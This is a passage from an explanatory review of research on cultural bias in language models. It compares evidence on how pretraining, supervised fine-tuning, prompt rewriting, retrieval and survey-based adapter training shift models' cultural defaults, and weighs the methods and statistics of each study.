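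Two models can store the same information in different coordinates. The researchers therefore rotated one model's representations until 3,000 common English words lined up as closely as possible with the other's. They then checked where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 contrasts, such as red against white or individual against collective. For contrast $i$, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is

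$$D_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\left|\,x_w^a \cdot u_i^a - x_w^b \cdot u_i^b\,\right|$$

where $x_w$ is the representation of concept $w$, $u_i$ is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other, and $n$ is the number of concepts. Even two English-only models disagree somewhat if their training starts from different random numbers. The researchers subtracted this ordinary disagreement, so a result above zero means that the bilingual model differs by more than chance variation in training would usually produce.

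They made four comparisons to rule out simpler explanations. In each pair of numbers below, the English-only model comes first.

| What the models have in common | Steps of English training | Total steps | English documents | Median excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Different | 0.18 |
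| Total training | 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Same | 0.53 |
| Total training | 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Different | 0.32 |

The excess was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons. It was small at the model's input and, on average, largest in the middle layers. It was also larger when the bilingual model was trained on half as much English, which suggests that the amount of English affects the excess.

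The comparisons with equal amounts of English therefore measure the effect of a second language better, but in them the bilingual model trained for twice as long. Training another group of models on something like computer code for the extra 1,500 steps would show how much of the 0.16 comes from learning a language.

The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. Each bilingual condition had only one training run, so some of these shifts could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining on other languages can alter English concepts. But Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test what the models write, so it doesn't show whether this makes answers more or less Western.

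### What supervised fine-tuning changes

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared versions of the same model using their open cultural questions, which make a model choose a place. The OLMo family is useful here because its developers released the base model, the version after SFT and the final version. The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B on 1,320 questions.

| | Base | After SFT | Final |
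|---|---|---|---|
| Countries or regions named | 102 | 151 | 158 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mentions of the United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| Mentions of Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |

*Normalised entropy* measures how evenly the answers are spread. If a model names $K$ countries and $p_k$ is country $k$'s share of the mentions, the usual definition is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

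Normalized entropy equals 1 when a model names each country in its answers equally often, and approaches 0 when one country takes nearly all the mentions. Suppose a base model names four countries 25 times each, so its normalized entropy is 1. After SFT, it names six countries, one of them 75 times and the others five times each. The entropy before normalization is about 0.96, and dividing by $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ gives 0.54. The normalized entropy falls even though the model names more countries, because most of its mentions are of one country.

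By this definition, OLMo-2-7B's answers before SFT were as varied as if it had used about 49 countries equally often. After SFT, that number fell to about 24. Later training hardly changed it for the 7B model, but reversed about half of the drop in the 32B version.

The researchers also compared the base and final versions of eight Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. Entropy fell in seven and rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B. The two larger Qwen2.5 models named fewer countries after post-training. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, while mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four. These figures support the researchers' claim of a sharp turn towards Japan, but not their claim of a similar turn towards the United States.

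The base and tuned models received different prompts, which weakens the comparison. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, their prompt included worked examples, two of which had answers naming a country. The researchers discarded answers that only repeated those countries, but the examples may still have made the models' answers more varied. Some base models also often failed to give a usable answer, including Olmo-3-7B, which failed on 608 of the 1,320 questions.

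As a check, the researchers gave three tuned OLMo models the base models' prompt. The United States and Japan still featured heavily, although the 7B models' answers were less stable than the 32B model's. All these tests were in English, where Japan's lead among finished models was especially large. SFT could have a different effect in Swahili or Amharic.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, provide more direct evidence that the choice of SFT data matters. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two public datasets and tracked the models' stances on topics such as immigration. One dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers. Training on it raised the share of neutral responses about immigration by 38 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on the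 other dataset, Alpaca, raised the share of neutral responses by one point and the share of supportive ones by 15.

Preference training usually changed these stances less than SFT did, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The study covers only political opinions, but there is no obvious reason SFT data would affect these but not cultural values.

A bias that enters during SFT may also be reversible. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers that mixed Democratic and Republican majority opinions in different proportions, producing models that ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought all of them to about equal agreement with both parties. A common form of preference training on the same even mixture left the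 models' initial leanings mostly unchanged.

The test questions were about material the training data covered. A small, balanced dataset can therefore correct a learned preference on the topics it includes, but it may not do so on others.

### Stereotypes that form early

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about when bias emerges, based partly on the same OLMo 2 models. They gave models pairs of sentences, such as one calling people in Italy lazy and another calling them diligent, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. In the 1B version of OLMo 2, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then changed little through SFT and the later stages.

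They also used activation patching to check whether post-training changes the internal basis of these preferences. They added random noise to the word for the social group, which disrupted the preference, and then restored part of the model's original state. In the tuned model, a state from the base model restored the preference about as well as the tuned model's own state, and vice versa. This held in small models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families.

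The two sets of results are compatible because sentence probabilities reflect associations in the model, while the open questions measure which country the model names as an example when it could name any. In the notation of the previous section, SFT could leave an association's strength $s$ almost unchanged but alter $c_t$, the extent to which a task relies on it. The sentence pairs also concern stereotypes about gender, race, nationality and similar traits, so they are only indirect evidence of a model's default culture.

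Pretraining can also influence later training. In preference training, developers often use a *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers and is usually built from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama and Gemma favoured different values. More preference data narrowed the gap, but a clear difference remained even after training on over 630,000 preferences. A bias that seems to come from post-training may therefore have started in the pretraining of another model.

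### Western and Chinese models

If developers pass on their own culture through training, models from different countries should express different values. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report such a difference in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, a short workshop paper from the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. The Western models they tested prioritized individualist values such as autonomy, while the Chinese models prioritized relational values such as harmony. The researchers attribute this difference to "cultural imprinting", first through pretraining text and then through refinement with human feedback.

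A comparison of finished models can't confirm this explanation, because Western and Chinese models may differ at both stages. Researchers would need to compare the base and final versions of each model. The country counts from Fernandez de Landa and colleagues allow this comparison for one Chinese family, Qwen2.5, and suggest that post-training contributes. Mentions of China rose after post-training in all three Qwen2.5 models, from 32 to 310 in the 7B version, and fell in all five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. These counts don't separate the effect of human feedback from that of SFT, and a model can choose China as an example without its answers reflecting Chinese values.

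Other studies found a smaller divide between American and Chinese models. In the survey by Sukiennik and colleagues, Chinese-made models matched the United States better than China, and in *Knowing But Not Doing*, American and Chinese models gave almost identical answers to everyday dilemmas. A Chinese model could still value harmony more than American models do while being closer overall to American respondents than to Chinese ones, so both patterns could be real. But a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of a model's answers on any particular task.

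### The hidden rewriting of prompts

Bias can also enter after training, through the software around a model. When someone asks a commercial image generator for "a living room in Italy", a language model often rewrites the request before the image model receives it. On the website, users typically can't turn this step off or see the rewritten prompt.

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined prompt revision in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 280 everyday English prompts that named no country and also submitted each one in 31 combinations of language and place, for a total of 8,960 prompts.

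Naming a place in the request changed the meaning of the rewritten prompt. The change was smallest for the United States in all three systems, with scores of 0.21 to 0.31, and reached 0.47 for requests in Finnish that named Finland. Part of the difference may come from language, because the American prompts and the prompts with no country were in English, while most of the others were not.

The researchers then looked for distinctive words that the rewriter added regardless of topic. For Egypt, these included "pyramid" and "sphinx". The problem was worst for Switzerland and the Nordic countries, for which the rewriter added words such as "snow" and "chalet" even to prompts about politics or advertising. The rewriter therefore stereotypes some wealthy Western countries at least as heavily as non-Western ones.

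To test whether prompt rewriting changes the images, the researchers gave original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They kept all other settings the same and had another model describe the images. The rewritten prompts added kangaroos and the outback to images of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones to images of the United Kingdom. The score for repeating a narrow set of details rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux.

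India was a partial exception. The image models already produced images of bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Some of the stereotyping for India therefore came from the image models.

This comparison covered only four countries and used only English prompts. A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effects of translation and rewriting. Rewriting an English prompt added details such as lederhosen and fondue, while changing the language mostly affected details with no clear link to Swiss culture, such as billboards. These tests establish that rewriting can cause stereotypes, but they can't show how much it affects the commercial systems' own image models.

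The rewriter is also a language model, so its stereotypes may come from its own training. A developer could still change its instructions or replace it without retraining the image model. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found that rewriting can also reduce stereotyped defaults in the image model Qwen-Image. Rewriting worked well when the method had information about the specific stereotype in the prompt, but much less well when it had to retrieve that information.

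### Uneven material and narrower use

Many of these results fit an account in which pretraining supplies uneven cultural material and SFT narrows what the model uses. This would explain how a tuned model can name more countries than its base model and still favour a few of them. It also fits the pumpkin example and the steering experiments, in which models had local knowledge that they didn't use by default. *Where Culture Fades* similarly concludes that two image models had the relevant cultural knowledge but didn't activate it enough when prompted in different languages.

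The narrowing account explains the Arabic results less well. BLOOM, a base model with no SFT, already preferred Western items in the earlier gap-filling test, so a Western preference can exist before SFT. Narrowing does not explain why a model overlooks a town whose name is also a common word.

On average, the eight base models mentioned the United States 299 times and Japan 148 times, while their final versions mentioned the two countries 343 and 341 times. If Japan's rise is real, SFT must also do more than narrow the choices, because making a model favour its most common answers would normally help the country that was already ahead. Unless Japan was already the most common answer to many individual questions, post-training added a new preference for it.

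The origin of the individualist tilt in personal advice is less clear, because none of these studies compared such advice before and after SFT. Bhatia and colleagues' work makes SFT data a plausible source, but a base model might already give individualist advice when continuing a letter about a troubled marriage. Researchers could check this by giving every version of the OLMo models the same opening sentences to complete, which would also avoid the problem of different prompts.

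## Whether prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning fix more than one task

If a model has local knowledge that it doesn't use by default, naming the country in the prompt may bring it out. If the knowledge is missing, it has to come from retrieval for each question or from fine-tuning. Any of these remedies can work on the task it was designed for but fail on others, and can also damage abilities the model already had.

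### Naming the country

*Cultural prompting* means telling a model which country or culture to answer for. After placing five GPT models on the map of cultural values, Tao and colleagues asked them to answer the same ten questions again as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries. They then measured how far each model's answers were from the country's real position on the map.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that got closer |
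|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The remedy works on its own task, cutting the average distance by 35% to 39% in the three GPT-4 models and by 12% to 16% in the two older ones. The most striking case is Jordan, where GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the remaining average of 1.57 is large, about the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

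For some countries, the prompt made GPT-4o's answers less accurate. These five had the largest increases:

| Country or territory | Distance, not named | Distance, named |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

All of these countries except Taiwan started very close to GPT-4o's default, so almost any change in the answers would have increased the distance. But their distances after prompting were also well above the average for all countries. When prompted, GPT-4o reproduced Jordan's survey answers far better than Finland's, a difference that was not visible in its default answers. Khan and colleagues had much less success with other prompts and a longer survey, so the benefit of prompting also depends on the prompt's wording and the test used.

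Cultural prompting helps on some tasks more than others. In *CAReDiO* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B played the role of someone from the culture in question. This raised its score from 61.1 to 63.9 on WVS questions and from 2.05 to 3.58 out of 5 on Prism, a test based on conversations between chatbots and people from many countries. On CulturalBench's factual questions, it gained only 0.1 points on the easy version and 1.7 on the hard one. Many of those questions already name the culture, so the role gives the model no new cue.

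Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested six models built for India and six general ones with prompts that name the country. The prompts moved the general models about 20% closer to India on the cultural map. On CulturalBench, all the models did better on American questions than on Indian ones. The prompts narrowed the average gap only from 16.1 to 14.4 points, and they lowered accuracy on both sets of questions.

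The same researchers asked 115 people in India to write short pieces, such as a description of a favourite food, and gave most of them suggestions from a model as they typed. When the prompt didn't mention India, 92% of the first foods and public figures suggested by Sarvam-M, an Indian model, were not Indian. When the prompt specified an Indian user, all its first suggestions were Indian. But the descriptions remained generic or exotic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story", and the finished essays were no closer to those Indians wrote without AI. The prompt changed the subject of the suggestions more than their viewpoint. Steering vectors avoided some of this stereotyping in the experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues described earlier.

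### Looking up local facts

*Retrieval* means searching a collection of documents or the web for relevant text and adding it to the prompt. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition on everyday knowledge in which many teams used retrieval. The organisers extended the BLEnD test to 33 language-culture pairs, with answers from native speakers. Teams could not train on the test data, and 62 submitted final entries. The main rankings use only the newly collected questions because some models might have seen the original BLEnD, released in 2024.

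The top-ranked entry for short answers identified the region in each question, retrieved the most relevant passages about it and passed them to GPT-5.2. It averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no retrieval. Results for individual languages varied much more.

| Language of the questions | GPT-5.2 with retrieval | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Ecuador) | 69.8% | 53.2% |
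| Basque | 56.4% | 46.0% |
| Irish | 48.8% | 41.0% |
| French | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Tagalog | 58.4% | 64.4% |
| Tamil (Singapore) | 51.0% | 65.2% |

The two systems used different models, so retrieval may have helped despite the tie. The scoring also adds error, since an answer counted only if it matched a native speaker's answer almost word for word. People who checked one team's Persian answers scored them 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer did.

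A fairer test is to ask one model the same questions with and without the retrieved text. A team called CultRAG did this and found that retrieval helped with underrepresented cultures, such as those of Japan and Ethiopia, but sometimes reduced accuracy for the United Kingdom and the United States. A model that can already answer a question correctly has little to gain from extra text, which may lead to a wrong answer. The multiple-choice questions left even less room for improvement, since GPT-4.1 alone got 92.7% right. The winning entry, which used voting and debate between copies of a model, got 94.8%.

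The competition did not test values or open writing. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrieval helps with stories as well as facts, etiquette and avoiding stereotypes. They built a collection of about 468,000 short documents and tried it with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. They also gave Gemini access to Google search.

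Search improved Gemini's results on BLEnD and on NormAd, the etiquette test. On BLEnD questions about Ethiopia, search raised accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best version that used the document collection reached 62.9%. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club. The document collection contained nothing about that club. Using the collection helped some models more than others.

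In the stereotype test, the model read a one-word description of a person, such as "exciting", and chose their nationality from four options or said it was unsure. Only "unsure" counted as correct. Gemini did best on this test without any retrieval, although retrieval had improved results on two other tasks. With search, it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often.

Nine people from each of ten countries rated how culturally informed Gemini's stories were. Neither search nor the document collection made a detectable difference ($p = 0.827$). Search sometimes led Gemini to summarise what a story might contain instead of telling one, and raters marked these responses down, which could have hidden an improvement in cultural detail. The researchers distinguish knowing facts about a culture from writing like someone who has lived in it, and suggest that retrieval mainly helps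 with the facts.

Ratings of stories can also be unreliable. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) tested story writing with and without added cultural knowledge. Two annotators' ratings of cultural relevance correlated at 0.9 for stories about Indonesia written in Indonesian, but only 0.4 for those written in English. A small improvement in the English stories would be hard to detect with ratings like these.

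Researchers have applied similar methods to values. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) cites ValuesRAG, which uses retrieval to improve cultural alignment. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) adds written cultural norms to questions from the World Values Survey. Success on a survey would not show whether the added text also changes the advice a model gives or the stories it writes.

### Training on survey answers

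Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether survey training helps models detect offensive language, which Zhang and colleagues doubted. They used ten cultural settings, each defined by a language and one or two countries. For each setting, they trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves without altering its original weights. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

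$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two small matrices learned in training, $r$ is their shared inner dimension and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The researchers used $r = 64$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training about half a million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The adapters learned from WVS questions and answers and reworded versions of them. The models then labeled 68,607 texts as offensive or not. The table compares each model's F1 score with only a prompt naming the country to its score after training.

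| Model | Prompt only | WVS adapter | Invalid answers before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20% / 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21% / 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 40.4 | 39.2 | 12–13% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 49.1 | 48.5 | 7–9% / 0% |

Only the base model improved. The share of invalid answers, which make no sense or ignore the required format, fell in every model. This suggests that the adapters taught the models more about following the format than about culture. The base model's 3.4-point gain could come entirely from more usable answers. In the instruction-tuned Llama, invalid answers roughly halved but the score still fell, so its judgement on the remaining texts probably got worse. More than half of the loss came from Spanish, where the score dropped from 39.1 to 25.9.

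If training had taught the models about particular cultures, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean texts and the Turkish adapter on Turkish texts. The researchers measure this with a score they call C-DIST. Let $M_{i,j}$ be the F1 score of the adapter for culture $i$ on texts from culture $j$. With $n$ cultures,

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

The following scores are invented.

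| | Korean texts | Turkish texts |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adapter | 40 | 30 |
| Turkish adapter | 50 | 45 |

On Korean texts, the Korean adapter scores 40 and the best adapter scores 50, which gives a ratio of 40/50 = 0.8. On Turkish texts, the Turkish adapter is the best and scores 45, so the ratio is 45/45 = 1. C-DIST is the average of the two ratios, 0.9.

A low C-DIST score means that adapters for other cultures often do better than the matching one. A high score is harder to interpret, because identical adapters would tie for best on every set of texts and score exactly 1, even though training had preserved no cultural differences. Qwen's score of 0.92 after WVS training may therefore mean only that its adapters behaved alike. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76.

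### Adding stories about etiquette

Survey answers record people's general beliefs, while NormAd contains short stories about whether someone's behaviour is acceptable in a particular country. Adilazuarda and colleagues added these stories to the training data. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects such as biology and mathematics, to check whether the training had damaged other abilities.

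| Instruction-tuned model | Offensiveness: prompt / WVS / WVS + NormAd | C-DIST: WVS / WVS + NormAd | MMLU: WVS / WVS + NormAd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 / 29.6 / 40.9 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 42.8 / 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 / 39.2 / 40.0 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 45.3 / 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1 / 48.1 / 47.7 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 68.3 / 67.5 |

The paper's tables disagree slightly on the WVS results for Llama and Qwen, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Llama gained about 11 points from the added stories. Better formatting can't explain much of that gain, because invalid answers fell only from 10.8% to 8.9%. Training on etiquette therefore seems to have helped with a different task, though judging whether behaviour is acceptable is fairly close to judging whether a comment is offensive.

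The researchers tried six combinations of WVS data, NormAd and Wikipedia articles about each culture, but none raised Gemma or Qwen above its score with a simple prompt. Both started well ahead of Llama, so Llama may have improved by gaining a general skill that they already had.

WVS training alone reduced the instruction-tuned Llama's MMLU score from 45.4 to 42.8, although the paper's text describes this as an improvement. The base model's average fell from 35.1 to 33.6, with individual adapters ranging from 19.7 for Turkish to 48.7 for Bengali. Training on NormAd alone cut the instruction-tuned Llama's score to 19.6 and Gemma's to 8.1. However, 72% and 83% of their answers, respectively, were invalid because they weren't in the required format, so these low scores don't show that the models lost knowledge.

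The gains on MMLU call for the same caution. Training on stories about manners doesn't teach a model mathematics, so Llama's rise from 42.8 to 50.4 probably reflects a change in how it handles multiple-choice questions. If so, the smaller fall after WVS training may not reflect lost knowledge either.

### Training that helps other cultures and topics

The best evidence of transfer between cultures in this study comes from a single adapter trained on survey data from all ten settings. With it, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 34.6 on offensiveness, compared with 28.0 for separate adapters and 30.0 for the prompt alone. The single adapter beat the separate ones in every setting except Greek. The base model hardly changed, at 27.4 compared with 27.2. The single adapter was trained on far more examples than any separate one, so the instruction-tuned model may have benefited from more training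 rather than from other cultures' values.

The scores for individual adapters may also reflect transfer. According to one table, the Spanish adapter, trained on Argentine and Mexican answers, did best on eight of the ten sets of texts, including the Arabic and German ones. But the paper's prose describes all the adapters as improving results on Spanish texts, so the table's rows and columns may be swapped.

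An earlier experiment found clearer transfer within a single type of task. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, trained the small model GPT-2 on survey answers from 55 countries about 19 moral topics, such as divorce and political violence. They held back some of the data and measured the correlation between the model's moral scores and people's answers.

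| Data held back from WVS training | Correlation before training | Correlation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of a country and a topic | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Entire countries | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Entire topics | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The model could have done well on unseen countries just by learning each topic's typical rating, since it had been trained on the same topics in other countries and people almost everywhere judge violence more harshly than divorce. Predicting unseen topics is harder, and the gain there was smaller but still substantial. The training also reduced the model's correlation with a separate set of English speakers' moral ratings, from 0.80 to about 0.71.

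*CAReDiO* compares four newer training methods on Llama 3.1 8B. CultureLLM, CulturePark and CultureSPA use survey answers or synthetic data based on them, while CultureBank uses descriptions of customs taken from TikTok and Reddit. GlobalOpinionQA measures agreement with national opinion polls.

| Training | CulturalBench, easy | CulturalBench, hard | Prism (out of 5) | GlobalOpinionQA | WVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
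| None | 68.8 | 36.8 | 2.05 | 54.5 | 61.1 |
| CultureLLM | 71.9 | 37.4 | 3.37 | 56.1 | 62.6 |
| CulturePark | 69.5 | 38.7 | 2.79 | 56.5 | 61.2 |
| CultureSPA | 69.1 | 38.2 | 2.81 | 54.1 | 58.5 |
| CultureBank | 68.0 | 12.4 | 3.40 | 57.1 | 57.9 |

CultureLLM and CulturePark improved all five scores. CultureLLM gained more on the easy factual questions than on the survey that supplied its training data. But most gains outside Prism were below two points, and the role-play prompt described earlier produced a slightly better average across the five tests than any of the four trained models. If the trained models also received such a prompt, some of their improvement came from it.

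CultureBank's score on the hard version of CulturalBench fell by two-thirds, while its score on the easy version barely changed. The two versions ask about the same facts in different formats, so the training probably disrupted the model's handling of the hard version's format. CultureBank's average over the five tests doesn't show this drop, because it is still slightly above the untrained model's.

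### Accurate answers with too little variety

Training on surveys can also make a model's answers too uniform. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a study from September 2026, had models simulate individual WVS respondents from 12 countries. Each prompt described one person in about 60 words, including age, religion, trust in others and general values. The models then answered a survey question as that person, and Ziaei compared the reply with the real respondent's. Her measure of variety is

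$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{people}}}$$

where the top is the standard deviation of the model's answers to a question for one country and the bottom is that of the real answers. A value of 1 means that the simulated people differ from one another as much as the real ones. Ziaei averaged this ratio over countries and questions.

She studied Llama 3.1 70B through the post-training stages of Tulu 3, which has publicly available versions of the model. She then trained the version from the preference-training stage on WVS answers. The Western group in the table contains Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

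| Version | Accuracy | Spread, all countries | Spread, Western | Spread, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Preference-trained version + WVS training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread of the model's answers and raised accuracy by less than a point. Training on the World Values Survey then raised accuracy by 8.2 points, but the model's answers had only half the spread of people's answers. For Nigeria, the model's spread was 11% of the human spread, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated people. In the real survey, the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 ("never")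 to 10 ("always").

The gain in accuracy is a form of transfer, because the model trained on 15 questions and was tested on six others. It predicted 57.9% of individuals' answers correctly, which is more than the 52.6% from always giving each question's most common answer but less than the 63.2% from always giving the most common answer in the respondent's country. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, improved from 38.4% to about 53% after similar training, about the same as always giving each question's most common answer.

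Some loss of spread is expected, because the most accurate guesses vary less than the real answers, as with GPT-5's estimates of everyday norms. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these descriptions would keep about 31% of the human spread. The WVS-trained model keeps more than this overall but less for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where it missed differences that the descriptions could have predicted. The base model's 1.22 isn't ideal either, since its simulated people varied more than real ones, perhaps because it was partly guessing.

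WVS training did reduce the distance between the distributions of simulated and real answers, from 0.69 to 0.55, so the answers became more realistic overall even as they became more uniform. Making the model's choices more random barely changed the spread. Replacing about 5% of its answers with those of an untrained Qwen model raised the overall spread from 0.51 to 0.62 and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36, on a slightly smaller set of test data. But answers from a less accurate model can add variety that doesn't match the variety in real answers.

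These averages cover six test questions, so they depend heavily on which ones Ziaei chose. Almost everyone gives the same answer to the question about the importance of family, so a loss of spread there does little harm. The simulated answers to the question about domestic violence had no spread in any country. The survey did not ask that question in the United Kingdom, which raises the British figure, the highest of all. Two other test questions also contributed to the value labels in the descriptions, but leaving them out did not change the overall pattern.

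The gap between Western and other countries is not inevitable either, since it was at most 0.08 in the Qwen models, before and after WVS training. The overall spread was 0.65 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both newer commercial models that had no WVS training.

### Models built for a region

Several countries are developing their own language models, partly so that AI will reflect local culture. Agarwal and colleagues tested Indian models on values, facts, etiquette and writing. These models had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, and most started from general models such as Llama, Gemma or Mistral.

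To measure opinions, the researchers used 94 poll questions on which Indians and Americans differ. They scored the overlap between two sets of answers from 0 to 1 and calculated each model's lean as

$$\text{lean} = \frac{\mathrm{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{India}) - \mathrm{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{US})}{1 - \mathrm{Sim}(\text{India}, \text{US})}$$

The lean runs from −1 for fully American to 1 for fully Indian. If a model's similarity is 0.6 to India and 0.7 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.5, the lean is (0.6 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2. Sarvam-M's average lean was about −0.22, further towards the United States than that of Mistral 3.1, the general model it was built from. Two other Indian models, Krutrim and Nanda, also leaned towards the United States, and the remaining three were close to neutral.

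A neutral result may reflect random answers rather than successful regional training. Two of those three models, Airavata and Gajendra, scored close to chance on etiquette, so their opinions may also have been partly random. Random answers can resemble Indian opinion on some questions. For example, 30% of Indians called military rule very good and 17% called it very bad, while 63% of Americans called it very bad. A model that spread its answers evenly would be closer to the Indian distribution than to the American one. Sarvam-M, by contrast, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

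The best evidence on cultural facts comes from comparing each Indian model with its general counterpart on the same CulturalBench questions.

| General model → Indian model | Indian questions | American questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

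There were only 46 Indian questions, so a change of two or three points is about one question. Regional training clearly didn't produce a large gain in Indian knowledge, but only Gajendra's loss on Indian questions is big enough to be worrying. The comparison also mixes the effects of regional training with those of instruction training. The general models had their developers' instruction training, which may have been replaced with something weaker in the Indian models.

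On NormAd, Sarvam-M got 35% of the Indian etiquette questions right when given only the country, compared with 61% for Mistral 3.1. It scored four points higher than Mistral on the American questions, so a general failure to follow instructions doesn't explain its lower score on the Indian ones. In the writing experiment, essays written with Sarvam-M's suggestions were slightly more similar to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o's (0.575 compared with 0.559). Sarvam-M also tended to suggest Diwali as a favourite festival where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on their Independence Day.

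The source of the training data may explain some of these failures. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra translated English instruction data into Indian languages, which can teach a model to write in Hindi but keep the American content. This can't be the whole explanation, because Krutrim appears to have been trained from scratch in India and still leaned towards the United States.

Results from other regions are also mixed. Qwen2.5 and AceGPT did not clearly match Chinese or Arab values in the surveys described earlier, and several Arabic-only models showed no preference for Arab items even when the sentence called for an Arab item. In one team's system for the 2026 competition, a general model debated each short answer with models specialised by continent or country. The system averaged 55.1%, below GPT-4.1's 59.5%, but did better on Irish (54.8% against 41.0%), Tamil in Singapore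 (79.2% against 65.2%) and Moroccan Arabic (36.4% against 31.2%). The regional models may have contributed to those gains, but the debate itself could also have helped.
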